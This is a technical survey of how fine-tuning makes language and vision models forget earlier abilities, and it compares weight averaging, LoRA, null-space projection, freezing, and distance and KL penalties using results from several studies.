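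The two-weight model shows why going halfway can keep most of the gain while avoiding most of the damage. The average of the starting weights (0, 0) and the fine-tuned weights (0.5, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25), the same point that the ball and L2-SP reached. There, the new loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, which is three-quarters of the full improvement. The old loss is 0.32 instead of 1.26, a quarter of the damage. In general, if both losses are quadratic along the line between the two models and each model is at the minimum of its own loss, moving a fraction s of the way from the starting weights to the fine-tuned weights gives 1 − (1 − s)² of the gain and s² of the damage.

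Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five variants of the same task, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy on the variants from 73.4% to 68.6%. A model whose weights were halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants, higher than either model in both cases.

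Averaging also did better than a distance penalty. On a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues varied hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of an L2-SP penalty, but changing any one of them never matched the best trade-off from averaging. Averaging also needs fewer training runs to tune, because a developer can test any value of s after a single run, while each penalty strength needs its own.

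Tian and colleagues applied TPGM to a CLIP transformer only once, at the end of training, which turns it into averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights, with a separate learned share for each layer. With settings that gave TPGM and WiSE-FT similar accuracy on ImageNet (82.4% and 82.1%), TPGM scored 51.4% on three ImageNet variants and WiSE-FT scored 50.7%. L2-SP scored 40.4% on the variants, no better than ordinary fine-tuning at 40.6%.

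All of this depends on the models on the line between θ₀ and θ₁ performing well. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the line from CLIP to its fine-tuned version, and they connect this to earlier evidence that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to lie in one connected low-loss region. But Tian and colleagues found that averaging drastically reduced performance for CLIP's ResNet-50.

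WiSE-FT also works poorly when the starting model is bad at the new task. In one test in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, a model for answering questions about pictures scored 54.4% before fine-tuning with LoRA and 86.3% after. WiSE-FT scored 71.4%, and it also did worse than the fine-tuned model on all nine related test sets.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning them on mathematical reasoning. The averaged models were more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from them also reached higher accuracy with less data. These gains are on the new task, so they don't show how much averaging protects a language model's other abilities.

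### Averaging during training

When a model forgets quickly, averaging its starting and final weights at the end of training may be too late. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-1B, a language model with a billion weights, to recommend products by generating their identification codes. Its average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.7 to about 15, the level of guessing, within the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps. No average of the starting and final weights was good at both text and recommendations.

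After every step, ORBIT checks how far the weights are from the starting weights, θ₀. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it moves the weights to the midpoint between their current values and θ₀. This leaves room for further training, whereas projection would return the weights to the boundary, which the next step would probably cross again. The number of steps between these moves grew during training and settled at around 3,000.

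Verma and colleagues mainly measure distance by the share of weights whose sign has flipped, with thresholds of 0.7% and 0.75%. This measure is quick to compute, but it doesn't count a weight that grows from 1 to 5, while it does count one that goes from 0.0001 to −0.0001. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights halves the update, but doesn't always undo a flip. A weight that has gone from 0.01 to −0.008 returns to 0.001, while one that has gone from 0.01 to −0.03 only returns to −0.01. They prove that enough repeated averaging restores every sign, and in their experiments one round was always enough.

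The table shows results for sports products. Recall is the percentage of cases in which the model's ten suggestions included the customer's next item. Soup-to-Go is an earlier method that averages the current weights with θ₀ at fixed intervals, here every 2,000 steps.

| Method | Text score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 | 3.76 |
| L2 penalty | 15.8 | 3.53 |
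| Soup-to-Go | 30.3 | 2.15 |
| ORBIT, 0.75% of signs | 29.0 | 2.58 |
| ORBIT, Euclidean distance 5 | 35.4 | 0.36 |
| ORBIT, Euclidean distance 50 | 35.7 | 1.26 |
| ORBIT, Euclidean distance 500 | 15.8 | 2.58 |

Repeated averaging preserved most of the model's general ability, but its recall was about a third lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The averaging may not account for all of the retention, because smaller steps reduce forgetting by themselves. Both averaging methods used a constant learning rate of 0.001, while the rate for ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 0.02. The penalty in the table was also tested at only one strength.

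ORBIT's advantage over Soup-to-Go, which uses fixed intervals, was clearer on toys, where ORBIT scored 31.0 on text and 4.40 on recall, against 28.6 and 4.36. With a model of 4 billion weights, the two methods scored about the same, with 47.9 and 2.58 for ORBIT and 48.1 and 2.54 for Soup-to-Go. Verma and colleagues tested no larger models.

They prefer counting signs to measuring Euclidean distance, but the three Euclidean thresholds they tried were far apart, each ten times the last. For a billion weights, a distance of 50 allows an average change of about 0.0016 per weight, and a distance of 500 allows 0.016. At 50, the model kept all of its text ability and learned relatively little, while at 500 it kept almost none of that ability. A threshold between the two might have matched the sign-based version, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

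## Does limiting the directions of change protect old abilities better than limiting distance?

In the two-weight model, neither L2-SP nor a norm ball leads to the good solution at (0, 1), because both restrict changes to a and b equally. Freezing a and training only b leads directly to that solution, even though it moves the weights farther than ordinary fine-tuning.

The benefit depends on picking the right direction. Restricting the weights to the line a = b also leaves one free direction, but training would end exactly where ordinary fine-tuning does. And if the new task needed a = 1, freezing a would make the task impossible to learn. In experiments, restricting directions has worked best when the directions were chosen using information about the old inputs. But few of those experiments held distance equal, so they seldom show how much of the benefit came from direction alone.

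### Low-rank updates

In LoRA, the most widely used of these methods, the low-rank addition to a frozen weight matrix W₀ is the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is usually far smaller than m or n. The constant α sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, LoRA with r = 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

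In LoRA, the matrix A reduces a layer's input to r numbers, and the matrix B turns these into a change in the layer's output. An input perpendicular to every row of A causes no change. This limits how many directions can change, but training fits both A and B to the new task, and nothing steers them away from the directions that old abilities use.

Low rank doesn't imply a short update either. If u and v are vectors of length 1, the matrix c·uvᵀ has rank one and Euclidean length c for any positive c. A low-rank update also concentrates its effect on fewer input directions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on every weight of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a Euclidean length of about 4.1, but it changes the output for an input of length 1 by at most about 0.13. A rank-one update of the same length changes the output by about 4.1 when that input lies along v. Koubbi, Hernandez and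 Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified model of attention in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* and found signs of a sharp transition from retention to forgetting as the norm of the low-rank update grows.

### How much LoRA forgets

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured new learning with programming and school mathematics problems, and old abilities with the average score on three tests of common sense and science. The table gives scores in per cent, with LoRA at rank 256 except where marked. New-task scores are each method's best, while most old-ability scores come from the end of training,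 so a row does not always describe a single model.

| Training data | New task: LoRA | New task: full | Old abilities: LoRA | Old abilities: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Code, questions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 (rank 64) | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, questions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting over the course of training and found that LoRA offered a better trade-off than full fine-tuning for code, but a worse one for mathematics. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, so lowering the rank works rather like strengthening a penalty. On the code questions, LoRA at rank 256 forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout. Neither weight decay nor dropout holds the weights near their starting values, so this comparison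 did not test LoRA against a limit on distance.

Full fine-tuning on code produced updates whose rank was 10 to 100 times LoRA's usual setting, which may be why LoRA learned less from raw text. There might still be a low-rank solution that full fine-tuning doesn't find. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), LoRA with a high enough rank matched or slightly exceeded full training at teaching Gemma-3-1B about more recent events.

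*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models with equal accuracy on the new task and found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, so its better retention is not only a result of learning less. At high learning rates, though, LoRA forgot more.

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to components of the weight matrices that they call intruder dimensions. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term responds to inputs along vᵢ and adds to the output along uᵢ, with a strength σᵢ called its singular value. Intruder dimensions are strong terms whose directions resemble none of those in the pretrained matrix. LoRA often added them, while full fine-tuning almost never did among the ten strongest terms. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, the researchers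 shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 0.3 of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Shrinking a term doesn't change its direction, so the size of a low-rank update still matters.

Studies that train a model on several tasks in sequence conflict. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next task, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with BERT, where average forgetting was 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy in that study, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks considerably less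 well when first trained on them.

The more recent *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) suggests that LoRA spreads its updates too unevenly across directions. Sawada and Goyal measured effective rank, which is 1 if a single direction dominates the update and r if all r directions are equally strong. At a nominal rank of 512, the effective rank was 265. They added a term to the loss that favors an even spread. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B at rank 896, the highest possible for the matrices they trained. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

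| Method | Perplexity on new data | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with the even-spread term | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| LoRA with a cap on its strongest direction | 4.40 | 15.7 |

The cap did almost as well, and Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effects of spreading an update and limiting its size. The even-spread term also left about 97% of the singular-value total in directions with no close match in the original matrix, compared with 96% for ordinary LoRA. New directions therefore aren't necessarily harmful, though Sawada and Goyal counted them differently from Shuttleworth and colleagues.

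Some of LoRA's retention may come from the output layer, which LoRA normally leaves frozen, rather than from low rank. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean text. LoRA at rank 16 raised the loss on old text by 0.121, while LoRA with the output layer also trained raised it by 2.820. Low rank mattered too in a second model, where training everything except the output layer at LoRA's high learning rate raised the loss on old text by 5.13, compared with 0.062 for LoRA.

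### Null-space projection

Null-space projection uses old data to decide which directions are free. A layer multiplies its input by W. Let the columns of K be the inputs that reach this layer when the model processes old examples. After an update ΔW, the outputs for those inputs are

(W + ΔW)K = WK + ΔW·K

If ΔW·K = 0, they are exactly the same as before, however large ΔW is.

To enforce this, the method multiplies each update by a matrix P that removes the part of an input in the span of K's columns. When those columns are linearly independent, P = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, so PK = K − K = 0.

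Suppose the only old input is (1, 1). Then, with a semicolon between rows, P = [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]. If the new task calls for the update ΔW = [2 0; 0 4], the projected update is

ΔW·P = [1 −1; −2 2]

For the old input (1, 1), the output changes by (1 − 1, −2 + 2) = (0, 0). For a new input (1, 0), it changes by (1, −2), so the layer can still learn.

The guarantee covers only inputs in the span of K. An old input that the sample missed, such as (1, 0.9), gets a change of (0.1, −0.2). If the update were a hundred times larger, that change would be (10, −20), while the change for (1, 1) would still be zero. In general, the size of the change for an input x is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖Px‖, where Px is the part of x outside the span. Distance therefore still matters for inputs outside the span.

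Protecting old outputs also limits what the layer can learn. If (1, 0) were a second old input, K would span the whole plane, P would be zero and the layer could not change at all. Even with one old input, no permitted update can change the output for (1, 1), even if a new task needs a different one.

A layer with d input dimensions and k independent old inputs has d − k free directions. Ordinary text soon produces more inputs than the layer has dimensions, so practical methods protect only the directions that old inputs use heavily. They find these from the matrix KKᵀ, whose size doesn't depend on the number of examples. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) adds each new task's inputs to this matrix, and *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) counts a direction as free if its singular value is below a small fraction of the overall size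 of the inputs.

The curvature argument also applies to a single layer. The total squared change in the layer's old outputs is tr(ΔW·KKᵀ·ΔWᵀ), so KKᵀ determines how sensitive those outputs are to a weight change, as the Hessian does for the old loss. Null-space projection therefore resembles elastic weight consolidation with a hard constraint instead of a penalty, but it also accounts for correlations between inputs, which a diagonal penalty ignores. If every layer meets this constraint exactly, the model's output on the old examples stays the same, because each layer passes unchanged inputs to the next. If the constraint holds only approximately, small errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

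*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect old inputs while ruling out fewer directions of change. In the OPT language models, a feed-forward unit is off, meaning it outputs zero, whenever its input signal is below a threshold. Units in OPT-1.3b are off in 96% of cases, and a unit that is off for an old token needs no protection on that token as long as it stays off. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each unit its own K, containing only tokens for which it is on. In a sample of 2,048 old tokens, the median unit was on for 11, so fully protecting it rules out at most 11 of its 2,049 directions, compared with up to 2,048 if all units shared a single K.

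With equal numbers of protected directions, separate projections led to less forgetting on OPT-1.3b than Adam-NSCL's shared projection at all six settings. Forgetting under Adam-NSCL grew from 1.1 to 4.3 times that under separate projections as the number of protected directions increased. On OPT-6.7b, the two methods led to about equal forgetting, but the model with separate projections learned more. The advantage applies only to layers whose outputs pass through a threshold, and an update can still switch on a unit that used to be off.

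In knowledge editing, this protection weakens as edits accumulate. *AlphaEdit* (2024) changes individual facts in a language model and builds K from a sample of the facts to preserve. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The edits succeeded 99% of the time, but the score on closely related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000, with losses in general ability and in refusals. They point out that the guarantee holds only for the fixed sample used to compute the projection.

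Projection and low rank can also work together. LoRA-Null, as *OPLoRA* (2025) describes it, starts the LoRA matrices in the null space of representative inputs. Starting there isn't enough to keep them there, because the gradient moves the rows of A towards the new task's inputs unless the method also freezes A or repeats the projection. (A softer option is an importance-weighted penalty on LoRA's weights, which reduced forgetting by about four points in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025).)

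### Choosing among singular directions

A developer without old data can look for safe directions in the weights. PiSSA trains the terms of the weights' singular value decomposition with the largest singular values, while MiLoRA trains those with the smallest, on the theory that the largest terms hold most of the pretrained knowledge. *Least but not Last* (2026) also tried the terms in between. In one of its tests, training the largest terms caused 4.6 points of forgetting, while training either the smallest terms or a group in the middle caused 2.1. The middle group had slightly better accuracy on the new task.

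Singular value fine-tuning (SVF) is stricter because it changes only the strengths σᵢ and keeps every direction fixed. In Sawada and Goyal's tests, SVF and two other tightly restricted methods kept perplexity on Wikipedia text at 13.0 to 13.2, compared with 19.6 for LoRA. But their perplexity on the new data stayed between 9.7 and 11.5, which shows they had learned little from it, and this partly explains why they forgot so little.

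Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, choose directions by the estimated benefit and harm of changing them. Their method, SVC, treats each pair of directions (uᵢ, vᵢ) as a channel. A channel's benefit is the squared size of the new task's gradient for its two directions, and its harm is the change that a step along this gradient would make to the layer's outputs on general text. Null-space projection sets this same change to zero. The general text is 30,000 passages of public web text and Python code, which stand in for the pretraining data.

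For each layer, SVC first excludes the channels beyond the point where cost begins to rise steeply. It then excludes any channel if another is better on benefit or cost and no worse on the other, and finally those with too little benefit for their cost. Training changes the strengths of all channels, but only the directions of those that remain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on eight tasks in sequence, in three orders. These are the results for Llama3-8B in the first order. Code and mathematics measure general abilities, and the last column is the average change on earlier tasks since the model learned each one.

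| Method | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Eight tasks, final average | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.2 | −10.7 |
| EWC | 0.0 | 3.3 | 33.0 | −10.1 |
| OSFT | 0.0 | 2.0 | 28.0 | −11.8 |
| LoRA | 28.1 | 44.2 | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| PiSSA | 28.1 | 39.4 | 47.8 | −2.5 |
| MiLoRA | 29.3 | 45.5 | 47.9 | −1.6 |
| SVC | 30.5 | 51.6 | 49.6 | −0.9 |

SVC had the best or joint best score on code in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and order, and on mathematics in 11. Its reference text included Python, which provided partial information about code, one of the two abilities tested. In one of the two exceptions on code, Qwen3.5-9B in the first order, SVC scored 43.3%, compared with 50.6% for LoRA and 54.3% for PiSSA.

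OSFT also restricts the directions of change, but it did no better than full fine-tuning. It uses data from earlier tasks in the sequence to choose the directions it protects, which would explain why it didn't preserve abilities from pretraining. That doesn't explain why the model also forgot those earlier tasks, so poor settings may be part of the cause.

In another test on Llama3-8B, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the same number of channels each time but varied which ones. The mathematics score was 2.7% with the highest-cost channels, 44.1% with medium-cost channels and 51.4% with the lowest-cost channels. The average on the eight tasks also rose, from 29.3 to 48.0 to 51.1. Choosing by cost alone did about as well as the full selection procedure, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from avoiding directions that general text uses.

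Distance may account for some of this difference. Changing uᵢ or vᵢ by a given amount moves the weight matrix by σᵢ times that amount, and the cost score grows with σᵢ. Training the high-cost channels therefore probably moved the weights farther, as well as in worse directions. Comparing updates of equal length would better separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

### Freezing parts of a model

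Freezing is the simplest restriction on direction, since the chosen weights cannot move at all. It needs no old data once the developer has decided what to freeze, but studies disagree about which parts are safe to train. VentureBeat reports that a University of Illinois team fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images. When the team trained only the attention projections, the models learned five tasks in sequence with no drop on other tests. Training the feed-forward layers caused forgetting, though freezing just their final matrix prevented most of it. But a module that is safe to train may not be able to learn what the new task requires. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to program, LoRA on the attention layers alone learned less than LoRA on the feed-forward layers.

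Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, select more finely, training only the rows of each feed-forward layer's final matrix that they estimate contribute least to answers on a broad knowledge test. They train the same number of rows in every layer, because concentrating them in a few layers made forgetting worse. When they trained 30% of the rows in these matrices to make Qwen2.5-0.5B rank search results, it ranked about as well as a fully fine-tuned model. Its scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.5%, compared with 84% for the fully fine-tuned model.

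That 84% probably overstates the ability lost. The fully fine-tuned model scored zero on two multiple-choice tests, worse than guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. Freezing more rows also didn't always help. The average loss was 6.1% with only 5% of the rows free, and Wang, Ping and colleagues think this may be due to the learning rate.

Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time to find out where forgetting occurs. When they trained models on Korean text, much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. At every step, a token that never appears in the new data gets a tiny gradient that lowers its score. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which turns these tiny gradients into full-sized steps. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to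 51% of forgetting in five settings, without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model removed only 0.4% to 12.3%.

Instead of freezing these weights, a developer can raise the small constant that Adam adds to its divisor, for the output layer only. This removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings with models of up to 12 billion weights, mostly without reducing learning. Han and colleagues also tried an L2 penalty on distance from the starting weights, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and Korean text. The penalty reduced forgetting only by also reducing learning, because it restrained both useful and harmful changes.

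Freezing the output layer does little to prevent forgetting when the new data uses familiar vocabulary. With English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of forgetting in two Pythia models. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%, but reduced learning by 6% and 4%. With Korean instructions, freezing the same layers reduced learning by 16% to 26% across three models, because the new task required changes to many of the frozen weights.

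## Is distance between weights a good measure of what a model forgets?

Two sets of weights can be far apart and compute the same function. A ReLU unit multiplies its input x by a weight a, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by an output weight b. If both weights start at 1, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 moves them from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), a distance of about 9, but leaves the output unchanged for every x. L2-SP would penalise this move heavily, and a norm ball of radius 1 would forbid it, even though the model has forgotten nothing.

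A short move can also do a lot of damage. Lowering b by 0.1 reduces the unit's output to zero if the weights start at (10, 0.1), but only by a tenth if they start at (1, 1).

Accounting for curvature does not solve the problem for large moves. Suppose the old task is to output 1 when x is 1, so the old loss is ½(ab − 1)². At (1, 1) every entry of the Hessian is 1, and the formula ½ δᵀHδ predicts that moving to (10, 0.1) will raise the loss by ½(9 − 0.9)², or 32.8, but the loss does not actually change. With λ = 1, the diagonal penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is even higher, at 40.9, because it also leaves out the interaction between the two weights.

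Plain gradient descent tends not to rescale weights this way, because the loss doesn't change along a rescaling and so the gradient has no component in that direction. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant in this example, which rules out a path from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Adam divides each weight's gradient by a different number, so it need not keep a² − b² constant. Distance can mislead because of the symmetry, but we need experiments to find out how often it does.

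### Which measurements predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues directly tested whether distance between weights is a good measure of forgetting. They wanted to explain why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed example answers, while reinforcement learning has it generate its own answers and learn from a reward.

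They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six benchmarks, including ones for common sense, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

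With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the model got better at the new one. With supervised fine-tuning, scores on old tasks fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry, the supervised models with 7 and 14 billion weights had the same trade-off as the one with 3 billion.

Finding the cause required far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues designed a small task, ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions solve the task perfectly. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images from the parity task and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much accuracy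 it lost on clothing.

The supervised runs used arbitrary correct labels. In one version, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits were labeled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. In the reinforcement learning runs, the network could settle on any correct answers. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved during training.

Shenfeld and colleagues then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each candidate measure. The R² of each curve is the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

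| Measure of change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted Euclidean distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
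| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

All the output changes were measured on the new task's inputs. When forgetting was plotted against forward KL divergence, runs from both training methods fell on a single curve, as did runs with different supervised labels. The measures of weight change fitted much less well, because some models forgot after small changes to their weights while others changed a lot without forgetting.

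The table omits plain Euclidean distance between weights, which L2-SP and most norm balls limit. The results for the other weight measures suggest it would not have done well, but this is a guess. The score for Fisher-weighted distance is more surprising, since for small updates this distance approximates the KL divergence on old inputs. The updates were probably too large for the approximation to hold.

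In the language models, forward KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They compared the measures only in the small network.

### The oracle experiment

If KL divergence determines forgetting, then supervised fine-tuning should cause very little forgetting when its labels require the smallest possible divergence from the starting model. In ParityMNIST, those labels are the starting model's probabilities with the wrong-parity answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. For example, if the model assigns a picture of a 4 probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "0" and 0.2 for odd digits, the new distribution is 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "0". Its divergence from the starting model, with the new distribution first, is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Labelling every even digit 0 would require a divergence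 of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, for the same picture.

Models fine-tuned with supervision on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution forgot less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a supervised model on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model, and the two models had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm. The oracle result alone does not show that weight distance is irrelevant, because labels close to the model's existing predictions may also require smaller weight changes.

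The same calculation helps explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. A model that samples its own answers and learns only from the correct ones is training on its current distribution with the wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, this one is closest to the current model in KL divergence, and that repeating the process leads to the solution closest to the starting model. The second result assumes a family of models that neural networks do not generally belong to. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a variant that never learns from wrong answers, and on chemistry it forgot as little as their main algorithm. An offline method that used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the benefit comes from training on the model's own outputs.

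### Sparse updates and rounding

Another explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less is that it changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding caused this pattern in their runs. They trained in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits, and rounding erased many small updates. For example, neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to such a weight leaves it unchanged.

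Repeating the training in the more precise float32 format gave models that performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. The updates also had full rank under every algorithm. A count of unchanged weights can therefore reflect the number format more than how a method protects old abilities.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting elsewhere?

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) later found a much weaker relationship in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained language models on new documents instead of new skills, using two collections. KUP has 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models had already learned, and BioASQ has 3,226 biomedical documents. They then correlated the KL divergence on the training documents with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability. A positive correlation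 means that models with a larger divergence tended to forget more.

| Model and documents | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only six models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which leaves less variation to predict. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small samples but still consider the results a challenge to the earlier finding.

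In Störk's theoretical analysis, forgetting depends on how the outputs change on the old task's inputs, not the new one's, so KL divergence on the new task may not always predict forgetting. If the two tasks' inputs use separate features, training can completely change the model's answers on the new task, producing a large KL divergence, without affecting the old task. In ParityMNIST, both tasks go through the same hidden layers, so a change in one is likely to disturb the other. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

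A single number also cannot show which abilities a model loses. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the news articles, its mathematics score fell by 25 points and its instruction-following score by 15, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by only 1.4. The abilities that had improved most during post-training, the stages after pretraining, tended to decline most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Fine-tuning seems to have pushed the models partly back towards their pretrained behaviour, which neither weight distance nor average KL divergence would show.

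### A poor predictor can still be a useful penalty

*RL's Razor* examines whether distance can rank models trained in different ways by how much they forget. A developer using L2-SP has a narrower question: whether a stronger penalty will reduce forgetting in one particular training run.

Limiting distance can reduce forgetting even when distance is a bad way to compare methods, as in the two-weight model. EWC moved the weights farther than ordinary gradient descent but caused much less forgetting, and distance was also a bad way to compare EWC with L2-SP. But within L2-SP, each increase in the penalty strength shortened the update and lowered the loss on the old task.

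Keeping weights close to the pretrained model can reduce forgetting in real networks too. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ten image tasks. Of these, L2-SP retained the most knowledge of other tasks. They nevertheless concluded that limiting how the model behaves works better than limiting its weights.

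A good predictor of forgetting does not necessarily make a good penalty. Low KL divergence may accompany good retention because the training data happened to suit the model. If the data is unsuitable, forcing the divergence down may mainly prevent the model from learning.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty acts on the outputs directly. Let p₀ be the starting model's probabilities and p the current model's. Training minimises

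L_new(θ) + β · average over x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where β sets the strength. A frozen copy of the starting model has to process every input as well, so the penalty costs more computation than L2-SP. With LoRA, the program can get p₀ by switching off the low-rank addition and needs no second copy. If the weights change without changing the outputs, as in the ReLU example, the penalty stays at zero. Despite its name, "neighborhood self-constrained" fine-tuning is also a KL penalty and sets no limit on distance between weights. Developers have also used KL penalties against emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

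The effect of the penalty depends on which inputs it covers. Suppose it covers the new training text, and let y be 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. With respect to the scores that the model turns into probabilities, the gradient of the ordinary loss is p − y and that of the KL divergence is p − p₀. The combined gradient, (p − y) + β(p − p₀), is zero when

p = (y + βp₀)/(1 + β)

Training therefore aims at a mixture of the correct answer and the starting model's prediction. If the starting model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, the target probability is 0.93 with β = 0.1 and 0.6 with β = 1. A strong penalty limits how much probability the model can learn to give correct tokens that the starting model rated as unlikely.

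This conflict is weaker if the penalty is computed on other text. If the starting model generates that text, the average KL divergence equals the ordinary training loss on it, minus a constant. The penalty then amounts to replay with the model's own text, which needs no old data.

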